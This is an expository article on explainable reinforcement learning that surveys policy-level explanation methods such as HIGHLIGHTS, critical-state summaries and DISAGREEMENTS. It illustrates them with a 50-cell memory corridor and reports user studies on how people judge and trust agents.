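# Explaining what an agent does over long runs: representative trajectories, behaviour clusters and finite-state models of recurrent policies

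## What it means to explain a whole policy

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a robot's workspace, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Training usually produces a large neural network. The network may act very well, but a person who looks at its weights learns nothing about what it will do next. Explainable reinforcement learning is research that tries to make such agents understandable to the people who build or supervise them.

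Much of that research explains single decisions. But when an agent acts over hundreds or thousands of steps, a person who has to rely on it wants to know how it behaves over the whole run. Researchers have tried showing people a few well-chosen stretches of behaviour, sorting the agent's situations into a handful of groups, and rebuilding the agent as a small finite-state machine that a person can read or a program can check. These methods come from reinforcement learning, and since 2025 researchers have applied related ones to the recorded runs of language-model agents.

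### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a task for such an agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the environment can be in and a set of actions the agent can take. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward rule gives the number the agent receives as a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, regardless of earlier states and actions.

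A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions from what it has observed. It can be deterministic, picking one action in each situation, or stochastic, giving each action a probability. Running the policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of consecutive states or observations with the actions taken in them. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward the agent collects in it is the return. Many researchers discount the return by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

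The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Many trained agents already compute Q-values, so using them for explanation takes little extra computation. The usual score for state importance, meaning how much the choice of action in a state matters, is calculated directly from them. But a Q-value reduces the whole future to one number, which predicts how much reward the agent will get but not what it will do to get it. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, start from this limitation, pointing out that a trained agent usually comes with a policy and a value estimate, neither of which gives a human operator the sequence of actions to expect.

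### Why an agent may need memory

We have assumed so far that the agent sees the state, but often it does not. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives only an observation, which may be the same in states that require different actions. It then has to use its history, the record of everything it has observed and done. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) therefore defines a policy for such a task as a mapping from histories to actions.

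In one example task, an agent starts in the first cell of a 50-cell corridor that leads to a junction. There it sees a cue, left or right, with equal probability. The other corridor cells are blank and look identical, but the agent can recognise the junction. In the corridor it can move forward or wait, and at the junction it turns left or right. The turn that matches the cue earns a reward of +1, the wrong turn earns −1, and every step, including the turn, adds a reward of −0.01. Without discounting, an agent that never waits makes 50 forward moves and one turn, so its return is 0.49 if it turns correctly and −1.51 if it does not.

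The junction looks the same whichever cue came first. An agent that acts only on its present observation therefore turns correctly half the time, whether it always turns left or chooses at random. If it walks straight to the junction, its return averages −0.51, whereas an agent that remembers the cue gets 0.49 every time. The agent has to remember only one bit, but it must do so through 49 cells where its observations give no information about the cue.

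This corridor task is a variant of the T-maze, which Bram Bakker introduced in 2001. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) lists the T-maze as a classic memory test in which the agent sees only four binary digits. Two give the cue and go blank after the first cell, one marks the hallway, and one marks the junction.

The corridor's blankness also matters because an agent can sometimes store information outside its network. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, studied simulated robots that imitate an expert, and they had to check whether a robot was storing a fact in the pose of its arm instead of in its network. The agent can't do this in the corridor, because no move it makes there changes what it sees in a way that could distinguish left from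 right.

The common way to give a policy memory is a recurrent neural network. Such a network carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from step to step. At time t it computes

hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the latest observation, usually together with the previous action, and u is a function that training has shaped. A second function then reads the action, or the Q-values, off hₜ. A policy of this kind is a recurrent policy. Whatever it retains of the past has to pass through h, and nobody specifies in advance what the numbers in h stand for.

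Lambrechts and colleagues measured what ends up in that vector on a T-maze with a corridor of length 50, although they did not set out to explain policies. They compared the hidden state with the belief, which is the probability of each possible state given the history. Moves in this maze have certain outcomes, so an agent that used its history perfectly would always know which of 102 states it was in (51 positions in each of two layouts), which amounts to about 6.67 bits. The hidden states of the best policies carried an estimated 6.5 bits or so of information about the belief, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the highest possible return. When the team added random variables irrelevant to the task, the information about them in the hidden state fell during training.

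The hidden state therefore contains the cue. One bit would have been enough to act well, but these networks carried several more, mainly about their position in the corridor. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that predicting Q-values, which their networks learned to do, generally takes more information about the past than acting optimally does. This makes a recurrent policy harder to interpret, because the part of the hidden state that will decide the turn is mixed with parts that won't.

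A longer corridor makes remembering harder to learn, but it does not add to what the agent must remember. Li and colleagues studied a related benchmark in which a network sees several bits, waits, and then has to report one of them. They proved that the memory required during the wait is the same at every delay. But none of the 32 training runs with two or three bits and a delay of 100 steps produced a network that passed their test for having kept the bits.

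### Explaining an action and explaining a policy

The best-known explanation of a single action is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the image that the agent saw. One common method blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this across the image. The map is brightest where blurring changes the output most. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) classifies such maps as feature importance explanations, which identify the features of a state that affected the agent's choice there. It distinguishes these from policy-level explanations, which describe what the agent does over the long term.

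Explanations of single actions, however many we collect, need not add up to an explanation of the policy, as the corridor shows. The agent went forward in cell 30 because waiting would lose 0.01 in reward and gain nothing. That fully explains the action, and the explanation would be the same if the cue had been the other one. It therefore leaves out the most important fact about the agent at that moment, which is that it is carrying the cue. The same is true in every other blank cell. At the junction the cue finally affects the action, but a map of the pixels still misses it, because the pixels show only a junction. The agent turns left because of a cue it saw 50 steps earlier, which is now stored in its hidden state.

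Li and colleagues quantify this by calculating how much information about the past the current action requires, beyond the current observation, and how much a policy must retain to act correctly later. Explanations of single actions can account only for the first quantity. One of their robots sees which side of an object to grasp and which slot to put it in, and then has to wait. During this first wait, the current action requires zero bits about the past, but the policy must retain two. After the grasp it must still retain one bit, for the slot, and after the placement none. In the corridor's blank cells, the current action requires zero bits and the policy must retain one.

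Topin and Veloso object that explaining one state at a time leaves out the actions the agent is expected to take afterwards, so a supervisor cannot use the explanation to judge whether to trust the agent or how competent it is overall. The objection holds even for policies that are transparent by design, such as a small decision tree, which chooses an action through a chain of yes-or-no tests on the state. A reader can explain any single action completely by following the tests. But the agent's behaviour over a thousand steps also depends on how the environment's state changes after each action. To find out that the agent ends up going in circles, the reader still has to run it or work through those transitions.

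Someone also has to choose which actions to explain. This choice arose in the user studies in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), because the explanations tested there applied to particular states. The baseline was to draw states at random from the agent's recorded play. In the corridor task, a random draw would return almost nothing but forward moves.

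In practice, people draw general conclusions about an agent from single-frame explanations. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. For 40 of these claims, researchers had started from the map and devised an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with further or more direct experimental evidence.

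Atrey and colleagues' main test case was Breakout, the Atari game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Trained agents are often said to learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it, and saliency maps of some frames do highlight the area around the tunnel. If this explained the maps, the highlighted area should move with the tunnel. But when they mirrored the brick pattern, either alone or together with the ball and paddle, the highlighting did not follow the tunnel. The original map was therefore no evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general, though it may still do so sometimes. Aiming is a behaviour that spans many frames, so a map of one frame could not establish it.

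The maps may add little even for predicting what an agent will do next. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) showed some people maps of the objects that mattered to a Pac-Man agent and others plain screenshots. The two groups predicted the agent's behaviour about equally well, although the results differed a good deal between game situations.

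Explanations of single actions are still useful. Somebody investigating one crash wants to know about that moment, which a summary of the whole policy may well have left out. Milani and colleagues also say that a policy-level explanation has to leave out details because it is a summary.

### Three families of policy-level explanation

Milani and colleagues divide policy-level methods into three families.

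One family of methods builds summaries from transitions, which are single steps from one state through an action to the next. These methods typically score the states an agent passed through by importance and show the highest-scoring ones with the moments around each. The resulting policy summary is a small set of trajectories meant to convey the whole policy. The scores favour extreme situations, where a wrong action would have serious consequences, so the summaries suit high-stakes uses. According to the survey, however, viewers do not learn how the pieces fit together, and in a complex environment the chosen moments may be so far apart that the summary is no longer useful.

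Another family of methods converts a recurrent network into a model with finitely many memory states, such as a Moore machine, in which each state specifies an action and each observation leads to a next state. These methods address the hidden state directly, but they apply only to agents that have one, and the conversion changes the agent. The original network may act as though it were following the machine, but it does not work that way internally. Researchers often treat the two as equivalent, but how closely the machine matches the network, called its fidelity, has to be measured.

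The remaining family of methods extracts clusters or abstract states. An abstract state is a group of states that the method treats as one, because they look alike or because the agent behaves similarly in them. A policy graph links these groups by the probabilities of moving between them. A reader then needs to understand only what counts as similar and how the groups connect. However, the grouping discards information, and the methods make some technical assumptions. Topin and Veloso's method, for instance, requires features that take only two values.

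In their 2022 survey, Milani and colleagues called policy-level explanation "less-studied", and their table of representative papers lists nine works under it. It now appears to be much better studied. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a larger survey with the same main title, sorts work published up to 2024 by what it explains. It lists 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action, and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions, for example by finding the time steps that decided a lost game of Pong.

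Much of the reversal comes from how the two surveys classify readable policies. Of the 176 works, 88 produce policies in a readable form, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. Saulières counts these as explanations of the policy because their output is a readable policy. Milani and colleagues had put decision trees under feature importance because a tree explains each action. About 40 of the 176 works fall into the newer survey's groups that correspond most closely to the three families (sequences and critical states, graphs that imitate a policy, clusters of states, and maps of a network's internal representations).

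The share of this work that researchers have tested on people has hardly changed. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of their 49 papers, and Saulières found them in 55 of 238, so in both surveys about three papers in four proposed explanations without testing whether they helped people understand the agents. Milani and colleagues also warn that asking people whether they find an explanation useful is not enough, because a convincing explanation can still misdescribe the agent.

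## Choosing the moments to show: state importance and diversity

Almost nobody has the patience to watch every step of an agent's play. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) therefore limits a policy summary to k trajectories chosen from recordings of the agent, each consisting of l consecutive states and the agent's actions in them. It uses trajectories because a single state means little without context. One second of video from a self-driving car, for example, reveals hardly anything. In the experiments, k was 5 and l was 40, so a viewer saw 200 steps chosen from 50 complete games.

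To decide which 200, they scored each state by its importance:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the gap between the return the agent expects after its best action and after its worst. For a driver, approaching the right motorway exit is an important state because missing the exit means a long detour, while choosing between two equally fast streets to the same place is unimportant. Researchers had already used this score to decide when a trained agent should advise a less experienced one, and Saulières traces it to work by Clouse in 1996.

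### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

The algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, runs the agent in simulation and builds the summary as it goes:

1. It keeps a rolling buffer of the latest 40 states and actions.
2. At every step it computes I(s) from the agent's own Q-values.
3. It accepts the state if the summary has fewer than five clips, or if the state scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, which then drops out. The clips sit in a priority queue, a list that always gives up its lowest-scoring item first.
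4. Ten steps after accepting a state, it saves the buffer as that state's clip. The clip therefore holds 29 states before the important one, the important state itself and ten after it.
5. It cannot accept another state until 50 steps after the last one, which keeps the clips from overlapping.

After 50 simulated games, the five clips left in the queue are the summary. The method needs little memory because it never stores whole games. But because of the 50-step gap, if a moderately important state enters the queue and a far more important one follows 20 steps later, the algorithm skips the second.

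The five highest-scoring moments may also be five versions of the same moment. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant that Amir and Amir proposed in the same paper, changes the comparison in step 3. It finds the stored state most similar to the new one, for example by the distance between their feature vectors, and replaces that state's clip only if the new state scores higher. Suppose the summary holds a narrow escape from a ghost, scoring 10, and a detour for food, scoring 3, when the agent makes a second narrow escape, scoring 9. HIGHLIGHTS would drop the detour to make room for the second escape. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two escapes and keeps the higher-scoring one, along with the detour.

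### The Ms Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested both versions on Ms Pac-Man, where the player earns 10 points for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, and 200 for each ghost eaten in the short period after a power pellet. They trained three agents, for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively, so the correct ranking was known. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents each time they picked the stronger agent. Each participant judged all three pairs of agents under three summary methods, and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 7.

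The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with two baselines. "First" showed the first five stretches of play, as if the viewer had watched until time ran out, and "random" showed five stretches drawn at random. The odds of a correct choice were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with "first", and 2.38 times as high as with "random". If people chose correctly half the time with "first", that ratio would mean they chose correctly 92% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS; the same assumption for "random" would give 70%.

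The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the weakest and strongest differed so much that random clips were enough. "First" did particularly badly on the weakest and strongest pair, the easiest to tell apart. The strongest agent seems to have taken risks early in the game, and viewers mistook this for poor play.

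The second experiment compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, HIGHLIGHTS and random clips with 48 new participants. On the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. The difference was not significant on the other two pairs. Both versions beat random clips overall, with odds ratios of 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS. The 4.2 ratio may somewhat overstate the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, because people did worse with HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair than they had in the first experiment. However, the difference remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the HIGHLIGHTS results from both experiments.

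Viewers' confidence did not track whether they chose correctly. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips on only one pair, and viewers were no more confident with it there. In the second, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips on all three pairs, but again were no more confident. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised their confidence on the easiest pair, where it did not detectably improve their choices. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary think it was sufficient because they don't know what it left out. A supervisor therefore can't judge a summary by how well they feel they understand the agent.

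These experiments show that the clips help people rank agents, which is easier than predicting what an agent will do. A single visible mistake can be enough to decide a ranking. On the hardest pair, participants often explained their choice by noting that the diverse summary of the weakest agent showed a ghost catching it. HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard point of comparison despite this limitation, most recently in the user study of *From Actions to Words* (2025).

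### Critical states and calibrated trust

Somebody supervising a single agent has a different problem, which is to know when to take over. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, designed a summary for this purpose. They call a state critical if acting at random there would turn out much worse than acting well:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − averageₐ Q(s, a) > t

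where t is a threshold. They also give a version for policies without Q-values, which counts a state as critical if the entropy of the policy there is low, meaning that the policy puts most of its probability on a few actions. This only makes sense for an agent that acts randomly when its choice doesn't matter, and ordinary training can produce one that is nearly deterministic everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with a bonus for randomness. Even then they found the Q-value version more reliable.

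To avoid showing near-duplicates, they recorded 10,000 steps and kept the 10% with the highest scores. They then sorted these into ten clusters by the activity of the network's last hidden layer and showed the most critical state from each.

The viewer is supposed to compare the policy's list of critical states with the states she considers critical. If a self-driving car's list contains no red lights, she can refuse to use the car, or use it and be ready to brake. She should take control in any state that she considers critical but that is missing from the policy's list. If the list includes the state and shows the right action, she can let the car drive.

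Huang and colleagues first checked whether people react to errors in such a list. They showed 72 participants either hand-made sets of critical states from Pong or only the statement that the policy wins 95% of its games. People who saw the policy take a wrong action in a critical state trusted it significantly less. A missing critical state, or one that was not really critical, made no significant difference to their stated trust. This is a problem for the method, because viewers are also supposed to notice what is missing. Almost half of those who saw a correct set still took control unnecessarily in a critical state.

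A second study used two trained driving policies with similar crash rates, one crash per 700 steps and one per 640. The worse policy failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty participants saw critical states, random states or a one-minute recording. Only those who saw critical states took control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one. They also rated the better policy as more trustworthy, but this difference was not significant. Seeing critical states also made people less inclined to intervene with either policy, so the summary increased trust as well as calibrating it.

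### The scores in the corridor

We can work out these scores by hand for the 50-cell corridor task. At the junction, the correct turn is worth 0.99 and the wrong one −1.01, so the importance is 2. In the corridor, waiting is worth 0.01 less than moving forward, so every cell has an importance of 0.01. The first cell scores this low too because the agent's action there hardly matters, even though the cue it sees there determines which turn is correct.

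HIGHLIGHTS therefore correctly picks the junction, but a clip reaches only 29 states back from the important one, so it begins in cell 22. Even if all 40 places went to the junction and the states before it, the clip would begin in cell 12. The queue holds a clip of the cue for a while, because an empty summary accepts any state, but clips of the junction replace it within a few episodes. The viewer sees five clips of an agent walking down a blank corridor and turning, sometimes left and sometimes right, for no visible reason. They would naturally conclude that it turns at random, when in fact the turn depends on the cue.

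Diversity helps a little. If HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares states by what the agent sees, junctions look alike, while cue cells look different from both junctions and blank cells, so a clip of the cue can stay in the summary. But the viewer sees a cue in one clip and a turn in another, and has to guess that they are related.

### Whose judgement of importance?

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values, which are estimates. If the corridor agent forgets the cue, each turn is worth −0.01 on average, so the junction's importance falls to 0, below every blank cell. The agent turns the wrong way half the time, but the summary shows a turn only if a clip of a blank cell happens to run that far. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a weak agent may fail to recognise the states that people would consider important.

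They suggest pooling the scores of several agents, which would restore the junction if at least one agent remembered the cue. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, propose using human judgement, for instance by asking people to program their own agents for the task and looking for situations those programs treat differently.

When the aim is to compare two agents, the score can use both. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, find states where two agents choose different actions, let each continue for a few steps, and add up both agents' valuations of the states they reach. Amitai and Amir look ahead because two agents may each rate the other's action as bad, such as overtaking on the left or on the right, yet end up in the same place with nothing lost.

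Even a strong agent's importance scores may be wrong. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) compared the best-minus-worst gap with true criticality, the average reward an agent loses if it acts at random for n steps and then resumes its policy. They estimated true criticality by running the simulation many times from the same point. For agents without Q-values, they used the gap between the log-probabilities of the actions. In the Atari games Pong and Beamrider, the gap and true criticality were only weakly and noisily related. One Pong agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, yet the gap computed from its network was too small at some moments when a mistake would lose reward.

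They calibrated the quickly computed score against the simulations to turn it into a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen tolerance, with about 95% confidence. For one Beamrider agent, 47% of losses fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest margins, so a poor score can still be useful as a warning.

Calibration corrects errors in the estimates, but it does not help with the forgetful agent. Replacing that agent's turn with a random one does not lower its average reward, because its turn was no better than random. True criticality measures how much reward a mistake would lose relative to the agent's own play, so it is low in situations where the agent always plays badly.

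### The worst action

The gap also depends on an action that a competent agent never takes. If each corridor cell had a button that ended the episode with a reward of −2, the agent would never press it and its behaviour would not change. But the importance of the corridor cells would rise to between 2.50 and 2.99, and the junction, still at 2, would drop out of the summary.

Amir and Amir expected this kind of problem in tasks with many actions. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, found it when they moved from a Pac-Man game with four actions to the Atari version with nine. Several of the nine overlap, as "left" and "up-left" do in many places, and two of their three agents rarely chose certain actions. The Q-values of such actions can be arbitrarily low because the agent has seldom tried them. Huber and colleagues therefore replaced the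 worst action with the second-best. Amitai and Amir did the same, as did the studies in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

This deals with the button, but it fails when two actions do the same thing. Give the junction a second control for the correct turn, and the best and second-best actions are equally good. The gap is 0, and the junction drops below the blank cells again. Overlapping actions were part of the reason for the change, so this is an awkward weakness. The average used by Huang and colleagues is less sensitive to both problems:

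| Situation in the corridor task | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor cell | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Junction | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Corridor cell with the costly button | 2.50 to 2.99 | 0.01 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Junction with a duplicate of the correct turn | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

With the average, the button gives the last corridor cell the same importance score as the junction. None of the three formulas is reliable without checking the list of actions.

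Huber and colleagues also waited until they had recorded 10,000 steps before choosing states. They then sorted the states by score and added them from the top, skipping any state too similar to one already in the summary or in the context around it. This removes the flaw in the 50-step gap, since the highest-scoring state always goes in first.

### Extreme moments

The junction is one state in 51, and a summary made of junctions leaves out the other 50. An agent that wasted 20 steps in cell 5 would have a return of 0.29 instead of 0.49, but its HIGHLIGHTS summary would be the same. A score based on one action at a time misses small losses that add up. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the related objection that states with a large gap are not necessarily good examples of the states that a policy is trying to reach.

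How much this misleads people depends on what else they see. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) showed clips of three agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river, and analysed the answers of 77 people. Showing only the least promising moments could make all the agents seem to fail equally, and showing only favourable moments did not give a correct picture either. Combining opposite kinds of moments, such as frequent and rare situations, worked better. But a summary with one clip of every kind led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence.

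Amir and Amir propose that a summary should also convey how likely each situation is, so that viewers do not give one dramatic event too much weight. Neither HIGHLIGHTS nor HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does this.

### Connecting the moments

The corridor summary's main omission is the link between the cue and the turn. The simplest remedy is to show longer stretches. Viewers in the Frogger study judged the agents' relative ability reasonably accurately from a single trajectory running from a difficult moment to a favourable one, and they were more confident than with any other kind of summary.

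Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, score whole trajectories. In each state, they multiply the gap between the values of the best and worst actions by a second factor, then average the result over the trajectory. They tried several factors, including how decisively the policy prefers one action, and settled on the estimated value of the state relative to that of the goal. From the top-ranked trajectories they pick the one with the best outcome. At each state along it, they forbid the action the agent took, let the agent continue, and compare the result with the original trajectory.

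They tested this on good and bad runs collected throughout training. In Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line, the five top-ranked runs averaged 68.8 steps, against 70.0 when they ranked runs by the gap alone. The difference was much larger in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The runs they selected with their score had an average reward of 207 and an average length of 319 steps, while those they selected with the gap alone had an average reward of 117 and all lasted until the 1,000-step limit. Every forced deviation from the run they picked with their score made the run longer in Acrobot and lowered the reward in LunarLander. When they used the gap alone, some deviations improved the result.

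This is good evidence that the second factor finds successful runs. It is weaker evidence that the factor helps explain an agent, because Clifford F and colleagues did not test the result on people, and a supervisor also needs to see failures. It does not count against HIGHLIGHTS, which never averages the gap over a run. Clifford F and colleagues concede that their ranking offers less insight into a fully trained agent, because its runs are nearly identical in quality.

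In the corridor, showing a whole run puts the cue and the turn in the same clip, with 49 blank cells between them, but the score doesn't help pick which run to show. The average gap is 2.5 divided by 51, or about 0.05, whether the agent turns correctly or incorrectly, because the gap depends on the state, not on the action the agent takes there. Only the later step of choosing the best outcome distinguishes the two runs. With a corridor of 5,000 cells, the clip would also be too long to watch.

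All these scores measure the effect of changing the agent's actions. So does *StateMask*, which finds critical steps by learning where an agent can act at random without harming its final reward. The cue cell matters because of what the agent sees there. If we swapped the cue without directly changing the agent's actions, it would turn the wrong way and its return would fall from 0.49 to −1.51. By that test, the cue cell is as important as the junction. A score based on changes to observations as well as actions would identify both cells, though the viewer would still have to be told that they are connected. Policy graphs are one attempt to show such connections.

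## What viewers infer from a summary, and how to help them

A summary shows a few hundred steps at most, and the viewer has to guess the rest of the policy. Two people can watch the same clips and guess differently. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, therefore treat choosing a summary as a teaching problem. The policy π* is the lesson. The summary T is a set of k examples, each pairing a state with the agent's action there, and the viewer is a student who generalises from them by some method M. The best summary is the one that maximises

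ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

where π̂(T, M) is the policy the student reconstructs and ρ measures how similar it is to the real one. HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips without assuming anything about the viewer. Here the choice depends on M, so we need to know how people generalise.

### Goals or imitation

Suppose some clips show a delivery robot going around puddles on its way to a charger. A viewer may infer that reaching the charger is worth a lot and getting wet is bad. She then expects the robot to take the shortest dry route, even in a building that no clip shows. Inverse reinforcement learning does the same computationally, by inferring a reward from behaviour and then planning with it. Another viewer may ignore goals and predict by imitation, looking for the clip most like the present situation and expecting the same action.

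These viewers need different examples. For the viewer who infers goals, Lage and colleagues model the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the colour of a tile. The viewer doesn't know the weights w, but each action narrows them down, because the agent's choice a must have been at least as good as any alternative a′:

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The algorithm adds short trajectories until the inequalities from the summary cover those from the whole policy, so it favours trajectories that involve trade-offs. For example, a long detour around a puddle shows the viewer how large the penalty for getting wet must be. Another walk across a dry floor may add no new information.

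For the imitating viewer, the algorithm links all the states in a network, with stronger links between more similar states, and spreads the known actions along the links to predict the rest. It tries adding each remaining example to the summary, recomputes the predictions, and keeps the example that leaves the fewest errors. The summary might well include the walk across the dry floor, because that example shows the viewer what to expect in many similar states.

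Both models assume that the viewer can see whatever the action depends on, but in the corridor task she can't. An imitating viewer who has seen one left turn and one right turn at identical junctions has to guess the next turn at random. A viewer who infers goals concludes that the agent values both sides equally.

### When the assumed viewer is wrong

Lage and colleagues first tested the summaries on simulated viewers of both kinds. They used a gridworld with tiles of five colours worth between −100 and 100, a small Pac-Man game with one pellet and one ghost, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent reads six biomarkers and switches two drugs on or off. With summaries designed for them, goal-inferring viewers did better in the gridworld, and imitating viewers predicted more actions correctly in the other two tasks.

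A summary designed for the wrong viewer usually worked much less well. These are the simulated viewers' accuracies, on states outside the summary, for the four summaries that Lage and colleagues later showed to people:

| Summary designed for | Simulated viewer | HIV treatment | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitates | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Imitation | Infers goals | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Inferring goals | Imitates | 0.76 | 0.24 |
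| Inferring goals | Infers goals | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In Pac-Man, however, goal-inferring viewers did about as well with either kind of summary. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) also found that some summaries work better than others when they are designed for the wrong kind of viewer. In Pac-Man, a summary of two-step trajectories designed for goal-inferring viewers served imitating viewers better than summaries of longer trajectories did. In the gridworld, no summary they tried worked well for both kinds of viewer.

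They then asked 147 people to study one summary and predict the agent's action in nine new states. In the HIV task, 78% of participants described something like imitation, such as looking for the most similar blood test, and only one described inferring a goal. People who saw the summary designed for imitation predicted 45% of actions correctly, against 33% for the other summary and 25% for guessing. Matching the summary to the viewer therefore helped, but the nine test states exaggerate the benefit. On those states, the wrong summary cut the simulated imitator's accuracy from 0.67 to 0.33, a much larger drop than the one in the table.

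The gridworld results were less clear. About 27% of participants described inferring a goal and 15% described imitation, while the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Average accuracy was 38% with one summary and 37% with the other, compared with 20% for guessing. People who described inferring a goal got 66% right, and those who described imitation got 27%, but even the first group did no better with the summary designed for them. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to tile colour. Designers therefore have to anticipate which features viewers will notice as well as how they will reason from them.

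People reason differently even within one task, so Lage and colleagues suggest involving them in choosing the summary. Other researchers have tried to reduce how much viewers have to guess.

### Showing two agents in the same situation

Two good agents are likely to have the same important moments and to act alike in them, so separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries may look the same even if the agents differ almost everywhere else. When the summaries do differ, the viewer can't tell what either agent would have done in the other's situation. Amitai and Amir designed DISAGREEMENTS, the algorithm behind their two-agent importance score, to solve both problems.

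One agent, the Leader, plays the game. At every step the algorithm also checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take. If the actions differ, the Disagreer takes over for a few steps while the algorithm records where it goes. The algorithm then returns to the point of disagreement, and the Leader continues. After ten games the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.

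This produces far too many disagreements to watch, so the algorithm ranks them. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1 and defines the value V of a state as the sum of the two agents' valuations. The importance of a disagreement is

|V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

where s_L and s_D are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach after the same number of steps. The score is high when both agents agree that one of them ended up somewhere good and the other somewhere bad. The viewer sees the top five disagreements, with both agents on the screen at once.

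In the corridor, we could compare the agent that remembers the cue with one that always turns left. They act differently only at the junction, and only when the cue was "right", so every clip would show the difference that matters. The clips would not include the cue, though, so the viewer would learn that the agents differ but not why.

Amitai and Amir tested the method on Frogger with 74 people and three competent agents, which scored about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For all three pairs of agents, participants who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries identified the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The HIGHLIGHTS group often rejected the strongest agent because it seemed indecisive. Amitai and Amir attribute this to a single clip of the frog hopping back and forth between logs.

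Their second experiment asked 45 people how the driving agents in each pair differed, for example whether an agent prioritised keeping its distance or driving in the right-hand lane. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. It did worse on one question about the other pair, though not significantly, because the clips showed an agent speeding along an empty lane, which made distance look like a low priority for it. So the method is clearly better for choosing the stronger agent, but its advantage for describing how agents differ depends on which clips viewers see.

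People also have to compare an agent with its earlier version. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had participants correct an agent's moves in a gridworld with lava and coloured balls. The system then proposed replacing the agent's policy with the one from a bank of pre-trained policies that best matched the corrections. Participants were told that the replacement could be worse. They saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration. Showing the board with the largest score difference significantly improved people's ability to tell whether the update had helped, and it countered their tendency to assume that their feedback had improved the agent.

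However, the system needs the true scores to find that board, and the user is trying to judge those scores. One extreme board can also mislead the user, since a policy that is better on most boards may do much worse on that one.

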